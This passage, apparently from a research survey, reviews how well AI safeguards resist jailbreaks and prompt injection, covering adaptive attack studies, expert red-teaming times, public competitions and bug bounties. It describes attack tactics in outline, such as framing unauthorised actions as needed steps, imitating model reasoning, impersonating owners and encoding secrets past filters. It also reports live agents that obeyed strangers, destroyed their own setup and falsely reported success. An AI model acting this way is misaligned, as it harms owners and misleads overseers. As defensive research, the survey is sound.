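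The team also tested three commercial models with their normal safety settings but no added defence, and all three leaked every secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within 10 rounds, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300. Each model was attacking a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker or less willing attacker.

The output filter, a few lines of ordinary code outside the model, did far better. It blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks with the filter either alone or combined with the other defences, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. A persuasive argument can't change the result of a text comparison, and the operator knows exactly which strings to look for.

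The score of zero leaks shows that the filter stops exact copies of the secrets, but not that attackers failed to learn them, because the scoring also relied on exact text matching. If the model had spelled a token backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The team acknowledges that both would miss encoded or reworded secrets. It also describes attacks that inferred information from changes in the model's refusals, without the secret appearing in an answer.

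Another result weakens the paper's claim that the output filter was the only defence to hold. When the team combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1. A single secret was worth 0.3, so by the paper's own scoring no attack revealed a whole secret during the test, though the combination may have failed later. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

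Exact matching also covers only a small part of the problem. A login token has one correct form, but instructions for making a weapon can be worded in any number of ways, in any language, and spread over several answers. To recognise them, a filter has to judge meaning, which usually requires another model that attackers can try to deceive. Constitutional Classifiers, whose repair after release is described later, take this approach. Secrets can be protected more simply by keeping them out of the prompt and letting separate software use them, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

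### Whether the attackers had too much

One objection to these tests is that almost any defence breaks if the attacker has unlimited time and computing power. A test with no budget limit would count both a defence that lasts ten minutes and one that lasts ten months as broken, so it wouldn't help an operator choose between them.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that a good result reflects the defence and not a weak opponent. A defence can still rely, as encryption does, on attacks needing more computation than current technology can provide, but a cluster of processors running for a day is within reach. The team leaves attacks that need less computation to later research.

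This is a fair standard for anyone who claims that a defence is secure, but it is less useful to an operator who only needs to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Still, the search results didn't depend on a huge budget. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the attack with cheaper models in *SecPO*. They can run all 80 AgentDojo scenarios for less than $200, or about a third of a cent per attempt, even if every scenario uses its full 800 attempts.

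The attackers' main advantage was feedback. Their search used the agent's response to each attempt and, in the tests of filters, the filter's rating of how suspicious the attempt was. A stranger who sends a malicious email to someone's assistant normally sees neither. If the product is on public sale, he can get some of this feedback by practising on his own account.

Attackers may need to practise on the model they intend to attack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks developed on small open-weight models did not carry over to GPT-5. When they searched for attacks against GPT-5 directly, at least one of four independent attempts succeeded about 30% of the time. Practising on the target gives its operator a chance to notice the attacker, but only if somebody is monitoring use.

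### Success at a stated budget

By 2026, several groups were reporting how attackers' success rate changed with the number of attempts, which answers the objection more directly. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes counting every call to the target and plotting the success rate for each number of calls up to a shared limit. It also records the average number of calls used, counting a failed attack as having used the full limit.

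Even when attackers get only a few attempts, their success rates differ widely between models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) allowed its attack ten attempts per request and succeeded on every request to the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B and 96% of requests to Llama 3.1 70B. Doubling the number of attempts made almost no difference. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a different attack on Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded on 14% of requests after 5 queries and 31% after 40.

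The strongest prompt-injection test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 attacking agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and a ranking of their best attempts. The attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, and the targets had no external filters.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 queries | Scenarios resisted after 320 queries |
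|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Roughly doubling the budget raised the success rate against Argon from 13% to 34%. The last three models are open-weight. A company that builds an agent on one of them and adds only a system prompt should expect the agent to have very little resistance to an attacker like this.

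In the main test, the attackers' goal was always a harmless but unrelated action, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might resist more often if the action were plainly malicious. They also ran a smaller test with explicitly malicious goals against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, using a weaker attacker and only 25 queries per scenario. The model, attacker, goals and number of queries all differed from the main test, so the low figure can't be credited to the external defences alone.

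### Defences that held up better

Some newer defences have done much better against adaptive attackers than the 12 from 2025. Chen and colleagues worked on the weakness that defeated Meta-SecAlign. During training, they ran up to 240 attempts to find a strong attack on the current version of the model, then trained the model to resist it. They also changed the training goal. The earlier method kept the new model's behaviour on attacked text fairly close to that of the original model, which tended to obey the attack. The new method aims for

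new model's answer to text with the attack ≈ original model's answer to the same text without it

The developers can calculate the right-hand side because they planted the attacks and still have the clean text. In a test of instruction-following on Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, the search attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign's training on 93.7% of examples. Stronger training attacks lowered this to 60.9%, and the new goal lowered it to 13.3%. The team trained this model with attacks prepared on a smaller one, so even ready-made attacks helped when they were strong enough.

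On AgentDojo, attacks using the same kind of search and the same budget of 800 attempts as Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 78.8% of scenarios against a model with Meta-SecAlign's training and 8.8% (7 of 80) against one with the new training. The model completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The attacks that still worked cost $34.90 on average, compared with $5.92 without the new training. Most of them presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, the same approach that beat Prompt Sandwiching.

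The defence's own developers produced these results, although they tested it with types of attack left out of its training. The developers also assume that the surrounding software correctly labels which text to trust. Chen and colleagues do not consider prompt injection solved, and point out that a model can look secure by refusing too much. In one of their tests, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and they attribute much of the shortfall to needless refusals.

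OpenAI has tried a similar approach on a far larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a prompt-injection exercise left out of training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. That figure is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds could be higher. OpenAI used the same attacker for training and testing, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't. The company describes robustness as "far from solved".

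Defences that act outside the model have also held up in some adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a set of permissions. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The second figure comes from a single handwritten attack, with no search for stronger versions, and the paper calls the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive but not conclusive. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because their attacks would inevitably have failed in most scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, and this report discusses their drawbacks later with other limits on agents.

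Even a good result against adaptive attackers applies only to attackers of similar ability. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted all or nearly all of them for 150 queries, but a copy of itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could keep an advantage by training their strongest models not to help build attacks. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models already refuse, while several leading open-weight models still help. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the open-weight attackers succeeded against Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios, so the advantage currently looks real. It will shrink as open-weight models improve, unless the defences improve too.

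## Expert red-teaming: how many hours safeguards last

Most of the attacks described so far were automated and got much of their strength from repetition. Skilled people make fewer attempts and think about each refusal, so it makes sense to measure a defence against them by how long they take to break it, counted in working time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the main figures on this.

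### What the institute timed

The institute measures how long its experts take to develop a universal jailbreak that produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) explains that they look for a method someone could use repeatedly during a long harmful project.

The team has found such a recipe for every system it has tested, but the time needed varied enormously.

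| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | 30 |

In the 10-minute case, the tester used a method that was already public, while the 7-hour case required a new one. The later system's safeguards made an attack harder to develop, but the two finished attacks worked about equally well. The institute links this progress to better safety training, extra real-time monitoring, and more work on finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

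The last row of the table shows why a developer can truthfully report that its new model resisted experts for hours on the same day that people post harmful answers from it online. The reported hours apply to a narrow group of biological requests, and the posts are usually about other subjects. Protection was uneven even within a single category, and the institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

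### Effort rather than capability

The institute has found little sign that the problem shrinks as models become clever enough to see what an attacker is doing, although some people expected it to when Davies began this work. It therefore attributes the differences mainly to companies' effort.

The comparison within one model is the most convincing evidence, because the model was equally capable in both tests. It took 30 times longer to break on biology because its developer had built defences specifically for biology. Part of the gap may also come from the subject, since the institute says a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate users. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who can converse with the main model in an obscure language or code that the smaller model monitoring it doesn't understand.

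The institute doesn't quantify any company's effort, so outsiders can't check the conclusion directly. But it has worked closely with several of these companies, so its judgement deserves some weight.

For a system released in haste, the 10-minute figure for non-biological requests is probably the best available guide. Those requests faced the model's refusal training but not its dedicated biological defences, much as they would in a system with thin safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) supports this. Experts who kept attacking GPT-5.5's biological safeguards could get past the model's refusals, and only a separate classifier stopped the serious attacks.

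A company that builds on someone else's model may get some of these classifiers with it. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude Fable 5's classifiers on requests from outside developers' software as well as from its own apps. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model and frontier AI development. They wouldn't stop a customer from persuading the garden-supply chatbot to promise a refund the company doesn't offer.

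Haste can also make safeguards too strict. Anthropic (2026) writes in the Fable 5 system card that it prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers in order to launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. This made the model less useful to legitimate users. In SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*, the head of an IBM security research team complained that the model refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security. A developer can make this trade-off only if it already has classifiers to tighten.

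### Why nobody can repair a published model

The developer of a closed model controls the computers it runs on. If someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the model, adjust a classifier or close an account, and the change applies from the next message. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

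Someone running an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak. According to the institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. Anyone who runs the model can also leave out the separate monitors, and the developer has no account to ban. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. That comparison only holds for well-defended closed models, since the institute broke weakly defended ones about as quickly as open-weight ones. The lasting difference is that a closed model's developer can still respond after someone breaks it.

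A company that runs its chatbot on an open-weight model controls its own copy, so it can still protect the chatbot from hijacking by adding a filter, switching to a newer version or blocking a user. These steps don't stop anyone from downloading the same model and asking it for dangerous information, or from practising attacks on a private copy before trying them on the chatbot.

Developers might avoid the problem by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The institute reports early evidence that this can work while leaving useful abilities intact, but it is still unclear how well it works in practice.

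Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards matter. In late 2025, the institute cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on a closed model can therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability and give others time to prepare, but they can't prevent that access permanently.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026, the institute's published tests turned to cyberattacks. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, had several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a fast classifier that picked out conversations about computer security. The classifier passed these to a slower model, which judged what kind of threat each answer posed and blocked the most dangerous ones. OpenAI could also review, restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

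The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards stopped the attack. The model was already available to the public when The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the result.

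OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from its other outside testers, but this doesn't show whether the institute's jailbreak, or a reworded version of it, still worked after release.

OpenAI worked harder on the next model, reporting in the GPT-5.6 system card that it spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the card by the security company Penligent. These attacks kept working through long tasks such as developing software exploits. They also seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact, which matters because a jailbreak that confuses the model is much less useful.

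OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them, while the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

More work on safeguards seems to increase the time experts need to break them from minutes to hours. But even the very large effort behind GPT-5.6's safeguards didn't keep these experts out for long, partly because their methods were improving too.

### How experts tested Claude Fable 5

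Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills that only selected partners could use. One safeguard checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a classifier makes the final decision about anything this check flags. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

CNAS says the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. The institute's own statement, which Anthropic prints in the system card, is more cautious about the agentic work. Within a few hours, testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row with its tools, but they couldn't reliably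 get it to finish a long task. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

A few days after the launch, the US government ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic defended its safeguards, saying that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work.

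This is compatible with the institute's account because Anthropic's system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. The institute's attack worked on single questions but only partly on longer tasks, so it doesn't meet that definition. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a looser definition, under which an attack only has to work across a range of malicious requests. The attack on single questions might meet this one, although the institute's statement calls it a jailbreak without saying it is universal.

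Anthropic's claim is therefore accurate by its own definition, but it could easily mislead readers. One team was getting forbidden answers within hours. The "thousands of hours" are the combined work of government testers, private companies and Anthropic's own staff, not how long the safeguards kept everyone out.

Other testers received tasks such as building ransomware or exploiting a known flaw. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Apart from the bug bounties, the card describes these tests:

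| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success at building ransomware |
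| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed, uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's attacking program | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The unnamed partner and the institute both tested the launch version. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public and recorded no successes on single requests. The institute's testers developed their own jailbreaks and had a working attack within hours.

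The best evidence that the new safeguards helped comes from Anthropic's attacking program. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards and 73% on Opus 4.7. The program could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. But Anthropic built both the attacker and the defence, and the tasks were short.

AI4I's *A red team study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an independent automated test, covered a wider range of harms and found a smaller difference between the models. The strongest attack succeeded on 6.1% of harmful goals with Fable 5 and 11.5% with Opus 4.8. A panel of three judge models confirmed 702 harmful answers from Fable 5, covering every category of harm in the study. The attacking program often needed only one or two rounds of rewriting to get them. Safeguards can let through many individual harmful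 answers even if nobody has a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic considered the cyber classifiers stronger than the safeguards of any earlier model and expected them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It also planned for their eventual failure, promising to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

### The newest models

For models released since then, most of the evidence comes from their developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training methods, which suggests that the figure describes the model's own refusals rather than all its safeguards together.

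The Astra system card adds that OpenAI retried the jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new automated attacks. Repeating old attacks shows whether earlier fixes still hold, but it is only a static test.

Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but to allow some searching for software flaws. A fair comparison of the two models would have to leave out requests that only Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block. The institute didn't get to test Mythos 5.1, the version for selected partners, before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. These tests depend on developers' cooperation, so a missing result may mean only that the developer didn't give the testers access.

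No title on AISI's list of red-team publications mentions how long it takes to jailbreak Astra, Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The list includes a September post about Astra, but it covers attacks that the model made without permission in simulations. Google DeepMind's tests with cooperating agents measure Argon's resistance to prompt injection, but there is no sound way to convert a number of queries into hours of expert work.

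### How much a number of hours can tell us

Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". One reason is that each figure describes how long one small team took to find one attack, and luck affects that time. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute, however long he has been working. If two systems are equally strong and their times are independent, then

chance that one time is at least *r* times the other = 2 / (1 + *r*)

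That probability is 18% for a tenfold difference and 5% for a fortyfold one. So chance alone could plausibly explain the gap between 30 minutes and 5 hours, but is less likely to explain the gap between 10 minutes and 7 hours. Real experts learn as they go, which should make their times vary less than this calculation assumes. But the institute chose its examples to show how uneven safeguards are, so the typical difference between two systems may be smaller.

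The institute's testers also had help that ordinary attackers lack. According to eWeek, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions, early safeguards and data about the classifiers. Without it, an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But an outsider has no deadline, whereas the institute described its work on Fable 5 as "interim results from a compressed testing window".

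Results from different years are hard to compare because testers gain experience and better tools. The institute published an automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February 2026, so its experts had better tools for GPT-5.5 than for the systems they tested in 2025. Safeguards that lasted six hours in 2026 could therefore be stronger than safeguards that lasted seven hours a year earlier. The requests also changed from biology to hacking. The method doesn't guarantee success. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying it to Fable-style safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

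The institute also warned against comparing its Fable 5 result with those for other models. Some of the two days went into preparing the test, because the institute had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. A universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on agentic tasks had taken six hours, which suggests that Fable 5 was stronger, but the tests were too different to establish this.

Novices would take much longer than experts to find an attack, but they can use one that somebody else has published. CNAS therefore suggests judging a jailbreak partly by how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Anyone can copy a jailbreak if its exact text is published, but applying a general technique still takes some skill.

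A model that complies doesn't necessarily provide useful help. The institute cautions that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether an answer is correct or whether a novice could follow it. Its jailbreaks produce answers about as accurate as an unguarded model's, so the danger depends on what the model can do. In one of its studies, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Jailbreaking a model like that is serious, while the same ten minutes of work on a shop chatbot's small model might produce nothing that a search engine wouldn't.

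## Public competitions and bug bounties

Public competitions are the closest controlled substitute for what a system may face after release, when hundreds of strangers try different ways to attack it. Expert tests use small teams, often with the developer's help. In competitions, organisers put models in realistic settings, pay people to break them and record both failed and successful attempts. The AI centre at NIST, the US standards agency, helped with one of these contests, and NIST considers them a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure.

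### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people took part, about four times as many as in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. They made around 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models and competed for $171,800 in prizes.

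The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each giving an agent a job, some rules and simulated tools. In one, the agent is a medical clerk who may discuss only the current patient's records, and the participant has to obtain someone else's. In another, a calendar assistant reads a list of local events, and the participant writes one of the entries to make the assistant delete the user's appointments. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

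Over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. Instructions hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The paper calculates these two rates per session rather than per attempt, which is presumably why both are higher than 3.4%.

The automated judges counted some attacks as successes even though the agent had not broken the rule being tested. In one scenario, the agent was forbidden to write in French, and a participant passed by getting it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. In another, participants had to get the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin. One participant told it that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, which made the price seem fair.

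The paper also reports that most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries. In this separate test, the team replayed 4,700 successful attacks from the contest against 19 models. One attack per scenario was enough in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. The result applies to attackers who already have proven attacks, as anyone might once many people have published theirs. It doesn't show how long someone starting from nothing would need.

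### What changed in the follow-up

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second contest, which used only attacks hidden in material the agent reads. The contest added agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final message.

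| | 2025 competition | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The models, scenarios and definition of success all changed in the follow-up, so the similar success rates don't show that security stayed the same. Success rates in the follow-up ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but attackers made only about 320 attempts per scenario against it, compared with an average of about 1,900 per model in each scenario in 2025.

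The concealment rule also lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria, chiefly concealment, in about 53% of those, which gives its reported rate of 8.5%. Opus met the other criteria in only 24% of the cases where it carried out the action, so it probably carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, compared with its reported rate of 0.5%. An attack the user notices can still do harm, such as sending money to a stranger, though the user may be able to act sooner.

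Attackers could see the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a stranger would usually lack. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't manipulate an agent gradually. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a later test on one model, Kimi K2, suggested that reasoning helps a little in resisting attacks.

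Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest. This is consistent with the power law described earlier, because the contest counted every success, including repeated ones in the same scenario. The steady rate shows that participants hadn't run out of workable attacks by the end.

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the contest because fixed tests go out of date. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against production harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. The bounty should be more realistic than a contest with simulated tools.

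Newer models resist attacks better, but unevenly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in ranking well, but Claude models also did best in the follow-up contest, which involved staff from OpenAI and Meta.

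A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is more than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5.

Blocking one type of attack still leaves a model open to many others. The most successful type in the follow-up was text that imitates the model's own reasoning. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, an attack of this type succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against Sol. Yet Sol barely outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the Gray Swan benchmark.

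### Attacks that work on several models

When the organisers of the 2025 contest tried successful attacks on other models, 15% to 50% still worked, according to Zou's talk about the contest, *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. One template, with a blank for the harmful request, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

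The follow-up showed that attacks transfer mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, including 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. On each of the other models, the attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Hofer and colleagues similarly found that attacks developed on small open-weight models didn't carry over to GPT-5.

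A company with an obscure chatbot can't rely on attackers ignoring it, because someone may develop an attack on a famous, well-defended model and then try it on hundreds of weaker systems with almost no extra effort.

The contests also show the value of having many participants. In the follow-up, one participant contributed all 63 near-identical versions of an attack that worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Three other widely usable templates came from one person each. If those four people had not taken part, the organisers might have thought the models considerably safer.

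The earlier finding that capability explains only about 10% of the variation in robustness comes from the 2025 contest. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often selected contest attacks succeeded against those models, and found an R² of 0.097 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in robustness.

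The follow-up found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success. The squared correlation is 0.096, almost the same as before. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

Capability may matter more among one developer's models than across developers. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the still smaller Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which come from different developers, had nearly equal GPQA scores but attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. A buyer comparing models from different developers therefore learns little about their security from general test scores.

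### Two weeks with live agents

Contest scenarios are short, and most of their tools are simulated. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in early 2026 of six agents with real tools. The agents were built with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory and an unrestricted command line, and could rewrite its own instructions.

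Twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents, mostly by chatting with them or sending them emails. The paper presents eleven main case studies, one of which took place after the two weeks, and five more in which the agents largely resisted the attacks.

In many of the failures, agents obeyed people other than their owners. Two agents ran commands and handled files for a researcher who had no authority over them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Someone changed his display name to that of another agent's owner. The agent noticed the mismatched account in the original channel, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its memory and instruction files, and handed over administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before this approach worked, and one later reused it to make an agent send its contacts false accusations about a made-up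 person.

The agents also disclosed private data. One refused to give out a social security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email with the number still in it. Another gave a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine of them, to a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry.

Some of the agents' actions were destructive. A non-owner asked one agent to keep a secret and delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup instead, which the owner then had to reinstall. In another case, an agent agreed to follow a shared document of rules that a non-owner could edit. The non-owner added a list of banned members, and the agent removed them from the chat server.

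False reports of success made these problems harder to notice. The agent that wiped its email setup said it had deleted the secret, but its owner found the email still in the provider's mailbox. In another case, an agent started two programs that would run forever, then reported that it had set up a monitoring task. An owner who relies on such reports may take much longer to discover an attack.

The agents resisted several attacks that resembled well-known jailbreaks. One rejected more than 14 variations of fake system commands, as well as instructions hidden in an image or in encoded text. Most of the successful attacks were ordinary requests, lies about identity or appeals to guilt. Training against known attacks may give little protection when the wording doesn't look like an attack.

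Shapira and colleagues looked for failures rather than estimating how often they happen, so their results can't be turned into a success rate. The software was an early version with many faults. A careful operator would have given the agents far less freedom, but a hurried one might not, so this study is more relevant than most to systems with weak safeguards. Some of the failures look fairly easy to fix. For example, putting the owner's permanent account number in an agent's instructions would make impersonation harder. But the team considers prompt injection a structural problem, because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

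### How bounties work

Unlike a competition, which ends after a few weeks, a bug bounty can stay open for as long as the system is in use. The developer offers a reward to people who find a certain kind of flaw and report it privately. Three OpenAI programmes show how the terms can vary: the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and the permanent programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in July.

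| Applications or start | Models | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | GPT-5 | One prompt that answers ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| April–June 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | One prompt that answers five biology questions | $25,000 |
| From July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak for a preset biology challenge | $50,000 |

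OpenAI chose participants from applicants in the first two programmes, and the permanent one is private. Screening makes sense when the questions concern biological weapons, but it leaves a smaller and less varied group of participants than an open contest would.

More questions make the challenge harder. If a prompt gets an answer to each question 80% of the time, independently, it would get answers to all five questions on 33% of runs, but to all ten on only 11%. Timm and colleagues would call the prompt universal, since their threshold is 75%. The subject of the questions also matters. The universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.5 in six hours was for cyberattacks, so it wouldn't have met the terms of a biology bounty.

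The first two programmes reserved the full $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion. If ten equally skilled people each spend 100 hours on the challenge and one of them wins, they earn an average of $25 an hour. Many experts could make more elsewhere, so if a reward goes unclaimed, lack of effort may be part of the reason.

Anthropic has used bounties both before and after release. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Flaws found at that stage can be fixed before release. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers systems already in use and runs through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where the company also opened a programme after Fable 5's suspension. The Model Safety programme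 also aims to collect reports of jailbreaks that are already public and to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects new ones. Both efforts can shorten the exposure window, even if the safeguards stay the same.

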